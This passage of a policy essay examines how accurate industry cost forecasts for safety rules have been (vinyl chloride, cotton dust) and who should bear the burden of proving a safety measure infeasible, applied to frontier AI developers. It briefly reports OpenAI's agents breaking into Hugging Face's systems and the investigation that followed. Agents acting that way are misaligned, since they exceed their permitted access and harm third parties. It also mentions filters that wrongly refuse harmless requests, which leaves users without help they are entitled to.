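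The American programme to cut sulphur dioxide from power stations is a more famous example. Early industry estimates ran as high as $1,500 a ton, but by the late 1990s permits to emit a ton traded at about $150. Harrington and colleagues cite an economist who considers this comparison misleading. He puts the relevant forecast at $250 and the actual price at about $125, an overestimate by a factor of two rather than ten. The forecast of the first phase's total cost was accurate.

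Predictions that firms would close were inaccurate in the workplace cases. Foundries and grain companies both argued that new rules would cause them serious economic damage. The Office of Technology Assessment found no evidence that the formaldehyde rule had closed more than a few foundries, and few if any grain facilities had shut because of the rule that applied to them. Both industries were under economic pressure for other reasons, so counting every closure would have made the predictions look more accurate than they were.

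### Vinyl chloride

Vinyl chloride is the gas used to make PVC plastic. In early 1974, several workers who had handled it were found to have died of a rare liver cancer. In April, the government cut the permitted level in workplace air from 500 parts per million (ppm) to 50 ppm. It then proposed to allow no detectable amount, which in practice meant 1 or 2 ppm.

Industry said strict limits on vinyl chloride could not be met. In March 1974, the Manufacturing Chemists' Association called anything below 50 ppm "uneconomic and all but impossible to meet," according to *Quote*, from the Cry Wolf Project, a campaign website that collects failed predictions. *Vinyl Chloride Coasts On Safety Seen High* (Rolman, 1974) reported that a vice president of the manufacturer Tenneco expected to need two to three years just to reach levels five times the proposed limit. In July, a Hooker Chemical representative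 testified that the company's plants could not operate under the rule and predicted at least 50,000 job losses, according to the Cry Wolf Project.

Industry also circulated a figure of 2.2 million lost jobs, which was an estimate of the losses if all vinyl chloride production stopped. The estimate may have been right, but it is useful as a forecast of the rule's effects only if the rule would stop production, and the Labor Department disputed that it would.

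OSHA settled on a limit of 1 ppm, averaged over an eight-hour shift. Manufacturers sued, claiming among other things that the limit was technologically and economically infeasible, according to the judgment published by Justia. The appeals court upheld the rule in January 1975.

The industry then complied within 18 months, although OSHA had allowed seven years for the engineering work. Firms sealed leaks, improved ventilation, modified their reactors and automated more of the process, mostly as OSHA had expected. Within a year of the rule, a company was selling a new "stripping" process that reduced workers' exposure and made PVC production more efficient. The Office of Technology Assessment put total spending at about a quarter of the $1 billion forecast. Costs rose and production capacity fell, but only modestly.

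The $1 billion forecast came from OSHA's technical consultant, who also thought the 1 ppm limit infeasible. OSHA published no estimate of its own. The consultant's figure arrived after the public hearings, so outsiders had little chance to challenge it. The episode partly reflects OSHA's lack of independent analysis. OSHA later changed its procedures to give others more opportunity to comment.

Notes headed *Vinyl Chloride Safety Association Meeting* (1974) undermine the claim that levels below 50 ppm were nearly impossible, at least for some firms. They record what companies told each other in Cleveland on 24 May, eleven weeks after the Association's statement about 50 ppm. Conoco could already meet an average of 10 ppm at one plant and 25 ppm overall, and Diamond Shamrock considered 25 ppm "okay" at one of its plants. But Ethyl could not keep its peaks below 50 ppm, and nobody in the surviving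 excerpt claims to be able to reach 1 ppm. The notes don't show that the firms were lying about 1 ppm, and there was no real evidence at the time of how a plant could achieve it.

### Cotton dust

Cotton dust causes a disabling lung disease in textile workers. OSHA's 1978 rule cut the permitted level from 1,000 micrograms per cubic metre to 200 in yarn making, 750 in weaving and preparation for weaving, and 500 in most other operations. The rule survived a challenge in the Supreme Court.

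Participants in the rulemaking worried that small mills could not raise the capital, and equipment suppliers warned of serious bottlenecks if every mill refitted its machines at once. Both problems proved manageable. However, OSHA made the $280 million forecast, so comparing it with the observed $83 million measures the regulator's accuracy rather than the mills'. OSHA had circulated far higher estimates earlier, but those were for stricter drafts of the rule.

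OSHA had assumed that mills would add enclosures and ventilation to their old machines. Many mills instead replaced or rebuilt the machines to compete with foreign producers, and the modern equipment was faster, needed less labour and gave off less dust. OSHA had also overestimated how many plants and workers the rule would affect. Harrington and colleagues cite a separate analysis that put capital costs at $269 million, compared with a forecast of $1.4 billion, and operating costs at $29 million a year, compared with a forecast of $173 million.

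The dust rule's cost depends on what the mills would have done without it. Dust control was nearly free if foreign competition would have made them buy the new machines anyway, but if the rule made them buy sooner, part of the machines' price counts as a cost of the rule. Researchers can't observe what the mills would have done without the rule, so even an "observed" cost includes an assumption about that. The health benefit is clearer. The share of textile workers with crippling respiratory disease fell from 20% to about 1%.

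Some participants had asked for a limit of 100 micrograms in yarn making. OSHA refused because only some plants had achieved it in some operations, and research several years later found no new technology that would have made it widely achievable. The claim that the stricter limit was infeasible appears to have been correct.

### Why forecasts miss

The total cost of a rule is roughly

total cost = N × r × c

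where N is the number of plants, r the reduction each must make, and c the cost of each unit of reduction. Any of the three can be wrong, and the errors can cancel out.

Harrington and colleagues give a hypothetical example. A regulator expects 100 plants to cut their emissions from 100 units a day to 25, at $200,000 per plant. The forecast total is $20 million for a reduction of 7,500 units, or about $2,670 a unit. There turn out to be 200 plants, which emit only 50 units a day each and cut that to 25 for $100,000 per plant. The total is still $20 million, but the reduction is only 5,000 units, at $4,000 a unit. A researcher who checked only the total cost would judge the forecast accurate and miss these errors.

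A Canadian water monitoring programme is a real case with similar offsetting errors. It cost C$50.9 million in total against a forecast of C$43.6 million, which counts as accurate, even though the forecast for metal mining was about 248% too high and electric power companies paid almost twice what the regulator had predicted.

| Cause of error | Example | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
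| Miscounted plants or workers | Cotton dust | A count of the sites and people actually covered |
| Wrong starting level | The 1972 asbestos rule, where a consultant assumed exposures well above the real ones | Measurements from before the rule |
| Partial compliance | Lead, coke ovens | Measurements from after the rule |
| A cheaper option the forecaster set aside | Formaldehyde | The methods on sale when the forecast was made |
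| Innovation after the rule | PVC stripping process | The date when the new method became available |
| A change to the rule | Early cotton dust estimates | The version of the rule that the forecaster costed |
| Strategic overstatement | Possibly vinyl chloride | Private estimates that contradict public ones |

Partial compliance is the most misleading of these, because it makes an expensive rule look cheap. OSHA's consultant predicted that three steel firms would spend about $91 million on controlling coke oven emissions. They spent $5–7 million, mainly because they had not fully complied, and their cost per unit of reduction was higher than forecast. Lead smelters invested less than a seventh of the forecast sum. By 1994 most still exceeded the older limit that the 1978 rule had replaced, though respirators and better hygiene had helped reduce the lead in workers' blood.

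When complying with a rule costs less than forecast, researchers often credit innovation even though the cheaper method already existed. Foundries met the formaldehyde limit mostly by switching to resins that contained less of the chemical. These resins were already on the market when OSHA wrote the rule, and OSHA had discussed them, but it based its forecast on ventilation and enclosure. By contrast, an early forecaster could hardly have priced the compound that later replaced ozone-destroying CFCs in most new American car air conditioners. When an early forecast of the cost of phasing out CFCs appeared in 1986, nobody had a commercial process for making that compound.

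Strategic overstatement is the hardest cause to prove, because honest firms also give high figures. Before a rule is final, a firm has little reason to spend money on finding the cheapest way to meet it, so its engineers may quote the price of equipment already on sale. The regulator's review process can then preserve the error, because firms complain when an estimate is too low but hardly anyone has a reason to complain when it is too high.

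Delay can also make an accurate cost forecast wrong. If industry wins a postponement and uses the time to find a cheaper method, compliance costs less than firms predicted, even though their figure might have been right for immediate compliance. Harrington and colleagues note that delay does not always lower costs. A programme of vehicle emission tests started years late and still cost more than expected for the pollution it removed.

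### Costs that came in higher

When EPA banned the pesticide aldicarb in 1988, it expected the ban to cost $135 million in total. It correctly predicted which substitutes farmers would use but overestimated how well they would work. A virus then spread through potato crops, which accounted for only about 15% of aldicarb use, and may alone have caused more than $100 million in losses. EPA later allowed aldicarb again in some places.

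In the vehicle testing programme, the cost per car was only slightly above the forecast, but repairs removed far less pollution than EPA had assumed. An AI safeguard could likewise cost roughly what its developer predicted but prevent much less harm than expected.

Hospitals spent more than OSHA expected on controlling ethylene oxide, a gas they use for sterilising equipment, partly because many chose to go well below the legal limit out of concern about long-term health effects and lawsuits. Spending beyond what a rule requires isn't strictly a cost of the rule, so this case is a weak example of OSHA underestimating costs.

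OSHA's power press rule allowed factories to use sensors to start their presses if an independent organisation certified the equipment. European factories already used such sensors safely and productively. But no American organisation saw enough profit in certification to accept the risk of being sued, so hardly any factory adopted the sensors. OSHA had relied on an analysis from the early 1980s and did not update it before issuing the rule in 1988. AI regulators could face a similar problem. Anthropic says there are no well-established organisations to review its risk reports, so a regulator that wanted such reviews would first have to find out who would do them and at what legal risk.

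Governments usually underestimate the cost of their own projects. A researcher found that local officials in eight American cities had grossly overestimated how many people would use new railways and underestimated what the railways would cost. Harrington and colleagues point out that an agency and its contractors both want a project to grow, whereas firms facing a new rule usually do not want it. They also ask why innovation, if it so reliably reduces the cost of regulation, so rarely makes public works cheaper than forecast. This suggests that forecasters' incentives partly explain whether cost estimates are too high or too low.

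### Which cases become famous

The vinyl chloride case is famous because industry's claims were so wrong. A website that collects false alarms will contain few accurate forecasts, and there is little to write about when a firm predicts its costs correctly. Widely repeated stories can mislead even experts. Some experts consulted by Harrington and colleagues were sure that detailed evidence existed for particular rules, but the researchers could not find it.

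Their own sample has a bias of this kind, which they acknowledge. Eight of the 25 rules used market incentives, such as tradable permits or road charges, although such rules were a tiny fraction of all regulation. Regulators overestimated the unit costs of seven of the eight. Among the other 17 rules, regulators overestimated unit costs in five cases, underestimated them in six and were accurate in six, so the sample shows no tendency to overestimate the unit costs of conventional rules.

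Observed costs also exist only for adopted rules. If a regulator believes an infeasibility claim and abandons the rule, nobody learns whether the claim was true. The record therefore leaves out the objections that stopped a rule and can't show how many of them were justified.

The apparent accuracy of forecasts also depends on which one is chosen. The 1986 forecast for CFCs was too high, while EPA's forecast two years later was, if anything, too low, partly because governments sped up the phase-out. Critics of industry and critics of regulation could each cite a true example from this case.

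### Applying the record to AI developers

Complying with the vinyl chloride rule cost a quarter of the forecast, but none of the rules in these studies concerned software, so it would be a mistake to apply that ratio to an AI developer's estimate. The cases are more useful for deciding what to ask about a claim.

Karnofsky claims that Anthropic could not protect its models from state-backed thieves within two years without something like a pause. Manufacturers made similar claims about limits on vinyl chloride and lead. PVC makers were given seven years to meet their new limit and needed 18 months. Lead smelters were given five years and were still far from theirs after more than 15. Neither industry had plants that routinely met its new limit, so no one could have distinguished the two cases by the lack of a working example. But PVC makers mostly had to apply familiar methods more thoroughly,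 while OSHA expected lead smelters to adopt new processes that never succeeded commercially, and the price of lead then collapsed.

A reviewer could therefore ask how much of the work on SL4 is familiar and how much depends on inventions. Anthropic's repair of more than 18,000 security issues looks like familiar work, but its "moonshot" security projects suggest that some of the rest depends on inventions.

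A developer can directly measure how much extra computing is used by the filters that screen a model's conversations, and what share of harmless requests they wrongly refuse. It needs to report both, since a cruder filter may save computing by refusing more harmless requests. If a later version is much cheaper to run, that shows the developer has improved the filter, but not that the original estimate was exaggerated, unless the developer already knew of the cheaper design. To test its forecasting, the developer would have to write down the expected cost before building the filter, along with how much traffic it would cover and how well it should work.

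Estimates of what an AI law would cost are open to the same errors as OSHA's. Forecasters multiply the cost per system by the number of systems covered. They will overstate the total if they count every AI system when the law covers only the risky ones, or if they assume that developers would otherwise have done none of the required testing and record-keeping. Two forecasters who agree on the cost per system could therefore publish totals that differ by a factor of ten.

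## Who has to prove that a safety measure is infeasible?

Cost forecasts can be too high or too low, so a regulator judging an infeasibility claim will often have thin or conflicting evidence. It must still decide, and the burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence never improves. British workplace law puts this burden on the firm. American workplace law puts it on the agency when a rule is being written and on the employer afterwards. In a 1973 dispute over car emissions, an American court first put the burden on the carmakers, then moved it to the Environmental Protection Agency.

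### Britain puts the burden on the firm

The 1949 judgment that defined "reasonably practicable" concerned Joseph Edwards, a coal mine timberman who died when rock fell on him from the side of an underground road. Under the Coal Mines Act 1911, the mine's owner was liable unless it could prove that securing the road was not reasonably practicable. The rock fell because of a hidden defect, but the mine's officials had never considered whether they could support this road artificially, according to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary from a legal advice organisation. More than half of the roads already had such supports.

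The employer lost because it had no evidence. Nobody had to show what the supports would have cost, though an estimate from the employer might have helped its case.

Parliament put a similar rule into criminal law in section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, which requires a defendant accused of doing too little to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. Hansard's *Health and safety breaches proof* records that an MP asked the government in 1975 to move the burden to the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused because defendants "will already have considered as part of their statutory duty" which precautions were practicable. A firm that has done its duty should therefore have most of the evidence on file.

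Lawyers disagreed about what "prove" required. A defendant with an evidential burden only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. A defendant with a legal burden has to persuade the court. CMS's *Health and safety prosecutions*, a law firm's note, reports that a Crown Court judge ruled in May 2002 that the burden was evidential. In December the Court of Appeal ruled that it was a legal burden in *Davies*, a case about a subcontractor crushed to death by a reversing digger.

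The judges in *Davies* admitted that a jury might now convict a defendant despite a reasonable doubt. They thought this was justified, for reasons that the Court of Appeal's *AH Ltd & Anor, R. v* (2021) summarises. People who run a business in a regulated field accept the controls that come with it, and they know the facts on which their defence depends. If the prosecution had to disprove the defence, trials would focus on what the regulator thought the firm should have done rather than what the firm did. In the most complicated cases, the defendant might have the only relevant expertise.

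The last reason applies strongly to AI, because few people outside the leading developers have ever tried to secure or monitor a frontier model. Another of the judges' reasons was that defendants like Davies did not face prison. That was true in 2002, but since 2008 they have faced up to two years.

The *AH Ltd* case tested whether the rule still held after that change. A care home resident had died in 2015 after scalding water entered her bath, and the company and its director asked the court to reduce their burden to an evidential one. They argued that HSE had ample powers to investigate, that prosecutors routinely set out what a firm should have done, and that both sides call experts in almost every such case. The court refused permission to appeal because the House of Lords had approved *Davies* in 2008. *The Reverse Burden of Proof in Health and Safety Prosecutions* (Green and Moody,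 2021) notes that the court dealt with the crucial issue in three paragraphs because it felt bound. Although the ruling is good evidence of what British law is, it does little to show that the company's arguments were wrong.

Those arguments matter less when a regulator is deciding whether to exempt a firm from a requirement. Nobody goes to prison if the regulator refuses, so the presumption of innocence is not at stake.

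Before the burden of proof moves to the defendant, British prosecutors must show that the defendant owed a duty and that somebody was exposed to a risk. The judges in *Davies* said this was "not a formality". An injury makes it easier, since the House of Lords treated injury as a sign that the employer had failed to keep the person safe. An AI regulator that acts before any accident would have no injury to cite, so it would have to establish the risk from tests of the model, many of which the developer runs.

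### Can a firm prove a negative?

In British courts, a firm that claims it did what was reasonably practicable has to show only that this is more likely true than not. It does not have to rule out every other measure it might have tried. According to the case summary *Davies v Health and Safety Executive*, the judges also called this defence "flexible", because the law does not restrict how a firm may prove it.

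HSE's enforcement guide *Proving the offence* advises prosecutors to present evidence of the measures a defendant could reasonably have taken, even though they don't bear the burden of proof. Prosecutors may not be able to present this evidence later in the trial, and the sentence can depend on how far the defendant fell short. In practice, the defendant can then concentrate on a few named measures instead of having to rule out every possible one.

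A documented search that finds nothing can support a claim that no practicable method exists, and a more thorough search supports it more strongly. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 70% chance that such a method exists, and the firm searches for one without success. If the search had an 80% chance of finding a method that existed, the probability that one exists falls to about 32%, and the firm has met the British standard. If the search had only a 20% chance, the probability is still about 65%, and the firm has not met the standard.

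The regulator needs to know which options the firm considered, who tested them, how much it spent and why it abandoned each one. Since the firm chooses which options to examine, other people should be able to suggest ones it left out. For example, a security engineer might point out that an AI developer had priced new data centres but never tried cutting the number of staff who can copy a model's weights.

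### America divides the burden

The US Congress instructed OSHA to protect workers from toxic materials "to the extent feasible". If an industry sues, OSHA needs "substantial evidence" in its record to support its findings. In the cotton dust case, OSHA held hearings in three cities over 14 days and received 263 written comments. The record was about 105,000 pages long, according to the US Supreme Court's *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981).

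The textile industry wanted OSHA to prove also that the rule's benefits bore a reasonable relationship to its costs. The Supreme Court disagreed. It took "feasible" to mean "capable of being done", and held that Congress had already put workers' health above every consideration except those that made protecting it unachievable. Until then, OSHRC, the commission that hears employers' appeals against OSHA's penalties, had weighed costs against benefits when deciding whether a control was economically feasible. In *Sun Ship Inc* (1982), the commission acknowledged that the Supreme Court's interpretation ruled this out.

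OSHA still had to show that the industries it regulated could comply, and it did not always succeed. A lower court sent back the part of the rule on cottonseed oil because the record lacked adequate evidence that this industry could afford to comply. The industry did not have to prove that it couldn't pay. The gap in the evidence counted against the regulator, whereas at Edwards's mine a gap had counted against the owner.

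OSHA also conceded that engineering controls in weaving might be infeasible "even with massive expenditures", and this was one reason it set a looser limit there.

Once the rule was in force, much of the burden of proof passed to employers. They had four years to install the engineering controls and change their working practices, except where they could prove that this was infeasible. Meanwhile, they had to give workers respirators. This division makes sense in an industry with many similar factories, because OSHA can study a typical mill, but only the owner of an unusual one knows why standard ventilation won't fit.

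This division of the burden of proof would work less well for frontier AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) counts only "a handful of private companies" as developers of complete frontier systems. An agency would have to prove that a safeguard was feasible for those few companies, using information largely from the companies' own files.

An agency with the burden of proof has a strong reason to gather evidence but may not be able to obtain the best evidence. The textile companies could volunteer whatever helped their case, while OSHA tended to estimate costs only for methods it could defend in court. The rule survived partly because judges reviewed the evidence leniently. The Supreme Court asked only whether the lower court had badly misapplied the test, and declined to decide whether it would itself have found the economic evidence sufficient.

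### The carmakers and the moving burden

In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by about 90% by the 1975 model year. A company could ask for a one-year suspension, but it had to establish, among other things, that the technology was not available. William Ruckelshaus, the head of EPA, turned down several companies that asked, and they sued in *International Harvester v Ruckelshaus*.

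No car in the companies' tests had met the limits over the required 50,000 miles. EPA adjusted the companies' data using its own assumptions about matters such as fuel and replacing catalysts, and predicted that the carmakers could comply. The National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked for an independent study, had reported that the technology was not yet available.

In February 1973 the appeals court held that the carmakers had the initial burden of proof, but that their evidence was enough to shift it to EPA. EPA then had to show that its prediction method was reliable. It had not done so, and the court sent the case back. EPA held new hearings and in April granted the one-year suspension, with interim limits that were stricter in California. Most American cars of the 1975 model year had catalytic converters.

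Each side therefore had to supply what it was best placed to provide. The carmakers had to produce test data, and EPA had to explain why it read the data more optimistically than they did. An agency without its own engineers could not have given that explanation, and would probably have lost to any company that submitted enough documents.

The court also compared the consequences of a mistake. If EPA wrongly refused the suspension, a major carmaker might be unable to sell its cars, and workers and suppliers would suffer. If EPA wrongly granted it, new cars would be somewhat dirtier for a year. This comparison can be put as a formula. Let G be the harm from wrongly granting an exemption and R the harm from wrongly refusing one. A regulator that wants to keep the expected harm as low as possible should grant the exemption only if

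probability that the measure is infeasible > G / (G + R)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, the ordinary balance of probabilities. In the carmakers' case, R was large and G was small. If R was three times G, for example, a 25% chance that compliance was infeasible would have been enough to justify the suspension.

AI security may often be the opposite case. If a state steals a model that helps it make biological weapons, nobody can take the model back. A developer delayed by a few weeks can recover much of what it loses. If G were nine times R, the developer would have to make the regulator 90% sure. But R grows with the length of the delay, so the argument for a demanding standard is much stronger for a six-week delay than for the pause of several years that Karnofsky feared.

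### Why a silent firm should lose

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a model of a seller who knows more than the buyer about a product's quality. The seller can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. Both found that a sceptical buyer can get the seller to reveal nearly everything, because the buyer takes silence as a sign of poor quality.

The same reasoning applies to a firm and its regulator. Suppose a safety measure could cost a firm £20 million, £40 million, £60 million, £80 million or £100 million, and the regulator thinks all five equally likely. The firm knows the true figure and can prove it for free. The regulator will allow one extra month for every £10 million it expects the measure to cost, so the firm wants the regulator to think the cost is high.

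If every firm stayed silent, the regulator would assume the average cost of £60 million and allow six months. A firm with a cost of £80 million or £100 million would do better by proving it. The regulator can work this out, so it concludes that a silent firm has a cost of £60 million or less. The same reasoning then applies to the remaining firms.

| Possible costs of a silent firm | Average | Time a silent firm gets | Who gains by disclosing |
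|---|---|---|---|
| £20m to £100m | £60m | 6 months | Firms at £80m and £100m |
| £20m, £40m or £60m | £40m | 4 months | Firm at £60m |
| £20m or £40m | £30m | 3 months | Firm at £40m |
| £20m | £20m | 2 months | Nobody |

By the end, only a firm with the lowest cost has no reason to disclose, and its silence gives it away.

This chain can break when the regulator's decision is all or nothing, and a burden of proof is then especially useful. Suppose a firm is excused if the measure costs more than £50 million. The five costs average £60 million, so a regulator that judged silent firms by the average would excuse them all, including those that could install the measure for £20 million or £40 million. No firm would then have a reason to disclose anything. If the law makes silent firms comply, those with costs of £60 million or more will disclose their evidence and the others will install the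 measure.

### When silence means less

The result depends on strong assumptions that infeasibility claims often violate. For instance, proof may be expensive. In the example with months of extra time, suppose that preparing the evidence costs a firm as much as two and a half months' delay is worth to it. Firms at £80 million and £100 million still disclose. The firm at £60 million would gain only two months by disclosing, so it stays silent and gets four months instead of the six it deserves.

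Small firms have a serious complaint when they say they cannot afford the proof, because they may need engineering studies as expensive as a large company's but have less to gain from them. Regulators can ask for less evidence when the risk is small, or let firms share the work. The main trade association in the cotton dust case represented about 175 companies, and a joint study could have served many of them. A frontier AI developer as rich as Anthropic can hardly make this complaint, though a start-up that adapts somebody else's model might.

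The regulator may also not know whether the firm has any evidence. Suppose half of all firms, whatever their cost, have never investigated it. Some firms are then silent because they don't know their cost, and the average cost among all silent firms rises to about £51 million. A firm that knows its cost is £20 million can stay silent and get about five months when it deserves two.

The *Edwards* judgment offers a remedy, because the employer's failure to investigate did not help its case. If not knowing is treated the same as not answering, firms have a reason to investigate before anyone asks. Under this rule, Anthropic's lack of a published cost estimate for SL4 security would count against the company. Applying the rule to a safeguard too new for anyone to have costed would be harsh, and a short exemption with a duty to do the research would be fairer.

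Grossman and Milgrom also assumed that nobody can fake the evidence. A firm can prove what it has already spent, but a forecast depends on judgement, so an optimist and a pessimist can defend different ones. A burden of proof will therefore work better for getting firms to disclose test logs, supplier quotes and staffing records than for getting an accurate estimate of how long it would take to reach SL4.

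The firm in the example cares only about what the regulator thinks, but a publicly traded AI developer may also worry about its shareholders. It might stay silent even when its claim is sound, because it does not want them to learn that a safeguard would be ruinously expensive.

Finally, the firm must believe that the regulator will act on its scepticism. If rejecting the firm's claim would close factories, the firm may expect the regulator to back down and see little point in disclosing its evidence. American carmakers were in this position in 1973. This problem is a reason for regulators to have penalties for silence that are milder than a complete shutdown.

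### Putting the burden on AI developers

Researchers who want AI developers to write safety cases usually put the burden of proof on the developers. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues assume that a system is unsafe unless its developer argues convincingly that it is safe. A developer that has followed its own policy must still explain why meeting that policy's thresholds keeps the risk acceptable. A developer that relaxed a threshold would thus have to defend the new one.

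*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends "an affirmative safety approach" to compliance with risk thresholds, meaning that developers would have to show that they were within the thresholds. It also recommends that thresholds "err on the side of safety" where evidence is limited.

In one respect these proposals are stricter than British workplace law. A British employer can often continue with some remaining risk if it proves that reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate. Under a safety case of this kind, a developer that cannot show the risk is acceptable without a safeguard may not go ahead, even if the safeguard really is infeasible.

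Critics can fairly object that such a burden may amount to a ban. Buhl and colleagues themselves write that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with more dangerous capabilities. If that is still true when a developer builds one, the developer will be unable to produce an adequate safety case, even with honest effort. A ban may be the right result for a catastrophic risk, but a regulator should not impose one unintentionally through a documentation requirement.

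A regulator has options between approval and a ban. A safety case covers only a stated use, so a developer that cannot justify a public release might still be able to justify access for a few vetted customers. The regulator could also grant a temporary exemption, as the American clean air law did for carmakers, and require interim protection, as OSHA did with respirators. EU chemicals law also sets time limits on its authorisations. When the exemption expires, the developer must return with better evidence and can no longer claim that it lacked time to gather it. However, temporary exemptions tend to lead to more exemptions. After further postponements, the American limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide took full effect only at the start of the 1980s.

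The three arrangements would treat Karnofsky's claim about how long it would take to stop state-backed thieves differently. The British rule would require Anthropic to produce the missing schedule and an assessment of SL4. Under OSHA's rulemaking procedure, a regulator would have to show that SL4 was achievable without a working example from any developer. Under the approach in the carmakers' case, Anthropic would first present its plans and test results, and the regulator would then have to defend any more optimistic view.

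This last approach seems the best fit for AI, provided the regulator has its own technical staff. Developers have most of the expertise, so they should present their evidence first. But if a regulator can insist on SL4 without explaining how a company might achieve it, it could impose a long pause by mistake.

Putting the burden of proof on developers can also distort the evidence. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company has already decided. They report that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead. The same worry applies to infeasibility claims, because a company that must prove it could not do something has an incentive to record its failures carefully and leave promising experiments unfinished.

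## How can a regulator obtain the evidence and test it?

A firm that bears the burden of proof has an incentive to hand over the evidence that helps its case, but a regulator also needs the evidence that hurts it and a way to check both. Regulators in older industries have used compulsory questionnaires, outside experts, independent cost estimates, signed statements, whistleblowers and the testimony of competitors. The nearest equivalent in AI is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works in a developer's offices with access to its systems. Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting such evaluators in late 2026, but to study the risks of their models rather than the cost of safeguards.

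### Demanding the records

Section 114 of the US Clean Air Act lets EPA order the owner of a pollution source to keep records, measure emissions and answer questions. Inspectors may also enter the site and copy files. The power extends to companies that make pollution control equipment, so if a factory says it can't afford a device, EPA can also ask the seller what the device costs. The EU AI Act gives the European Commission a comparable power to request information from developers of general-purpose models.

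In November 2016 EPA used section 114 to question more than 15,000 oil and gas operators, partly about what it would cost to install methane controls at existing sites. It withdrew the request less than four months later, after a change of government and complaints from several states, although it still had the legal power to require answers.

Another weakness is that a regulator has to know what to ask for. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third and last visit, after they flagged gaps in the data. A less expert team might not have noticed the gaps. A regulator checking an infeasibility claim could therefore first ask for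 a list of the relevant budgets, schedules and test reports, including old versions, and then choose which to read.

### Sending in an expert

A regulator that lacks the skill to interpret the records can use an outside expert. Under Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom can appoint a "skilled person" to report on an online service, or require the company to appoint one whom Ofcom has nominated or approved. The company pays for this, and its staff must give any help the expert reasonably needs.

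Britain's financial regulators have had a similar power for more than 20 years. In 2014 the Financial Conduct Authority used it to have consultants examine how the Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses. The consultants found widespread inappropriate treatment, but they did not deliver their report until September 2016. An AI developer might release several new models in that time. Consultancies may also hope to sell advice to the firms they review, so it matters that the regulator, rather than the firm, defines the questions and receives the report.

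The expert could have a narrow task when checking an infeasibility claim. For example, a security engineer might need only a few weeks to check a developer's schedule for reaching SL4.

### Pricing the measure independently

The US road safety agency, NHTSA, can estimate the cost of a seat belt or an airbag without relying on carmakers. Its contractors buy the part, dismantle it, weigh and identify each piece, and estimate the materials, labour and overheads needed to make it. In 2004 NHTSA used these teardown studies to estimate that its safety standards had added an average of $839 to the price of a 2001 passenger car, about 4% of the total.

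A teardown works only if somebody already makes the product. It also reveals little about what the manufacturer spent on designs that failed, or on changing its factory.

To test a claim about a software safeguard, engineers working for a regulator could build a similar one around an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and measure how much computing it uses. This would be a reasonable check on the running cost of a filter, but a poor one on the cost of fitting the filter into a large company's products. It would hardly help with SL4, where most of the cost lies in changing how the developer's own staff and computers work.

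### Signatures and witnesses

A regulator can also ask an executive to sign the claim and face punishment if it is false. Since 2002, the heads of American listed companies have had to certify their financial reports, with up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying a false one. But it is hard to prove what an executive knew. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth, the first chief executive charged under this law, although all five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud.

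Proving that an executive lied is even harder if the signed statement is a forecast, because an honest forecast can be wrong. A regulator should therefore ask executives to certify facts. For example, a chief executive could certify that the company has disclosed every internal estimate of what a safeguard would cost. An undisclosed lower estimate in an engineer's files would then show that the statement was false. If the developer is listed, the regulator can also compare the statement with the company's share prospectus, which is signed too.

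An employee will often be the one to find that lower estimate. Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai, gave NHTSA internal documents in 2016 about engine defects that the company had not properly addressed. Hyundai dismissed him that year, accusing him of leaking company information. Hyundai and its affiliate Kia later agreed to penalties over the recalls, and in 2021 NHTSA awarded him more than $24 million. Few employees could wait five years for vindication, so a whistleblower law needs to protect their jobs and income in the meantime.

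AI staff may have similar fears. OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

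Even a well-protected whistleblower usually knows only part of the evidence behind a cost claim. An engineer may know that a security project took three months rather than twelve, but not how much revenue the company lost while it waited.

### Rivals and suppliers

Competitors and suppliers may know whether a measure works without seeing the claimant's files. EPA required makers of heavy truck engines to meet a strict limit on nitrogen oxides by 2010. Most injected a chemical into the exhaust to break down the pollutants. Navistar instead recirculated exhaust gas through the engine and could not get all its engines down to the limit. It kept selling the engines that exceeded the limit by using credits it had earned earlier for cleaner ones.

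In January 2012, with Navistar's credits running out, EPA issued an interim rule that let a manufacturer sell engines above the limit if it paid a penalty on each. Navistar's rivals had spent money on technology that met the limit, and they sued because they did not want a competitor to escape the expense. A court struck down the rule in June because EPA had not given the public a chance to comment first. In July Navistar, which had not been able to meet the limit with its own method, announced that it would adopt its rivals' technology.

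*Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) analyses why firms share information with regulators or withhold it. A firm that expects its information to lead to a stricter rule has a reason to withhold it. But firms in the same industry often have different interests, and a regulator can use this by asking them separately. The paper also stresses that firms and regulators deal with each other repeatedly, so a firm may share information so that the regulator will believe it next time. In the paper's view, informal contact helps, and strict procedures can discourage such contact.

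The investigation at OpenAI shows how depending on a developer's goodwill can affect what outside investigators report. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood stood by their findings, but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report. A regulator that can compel access has less reason to worry about that risk.

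Suppliers have a bias too. A company that sells security equipment to data centres will probably say that strong security is affordable. Its quotation is still useful if the company is willing to sign a contract at that price.

### Comparing one firm with another

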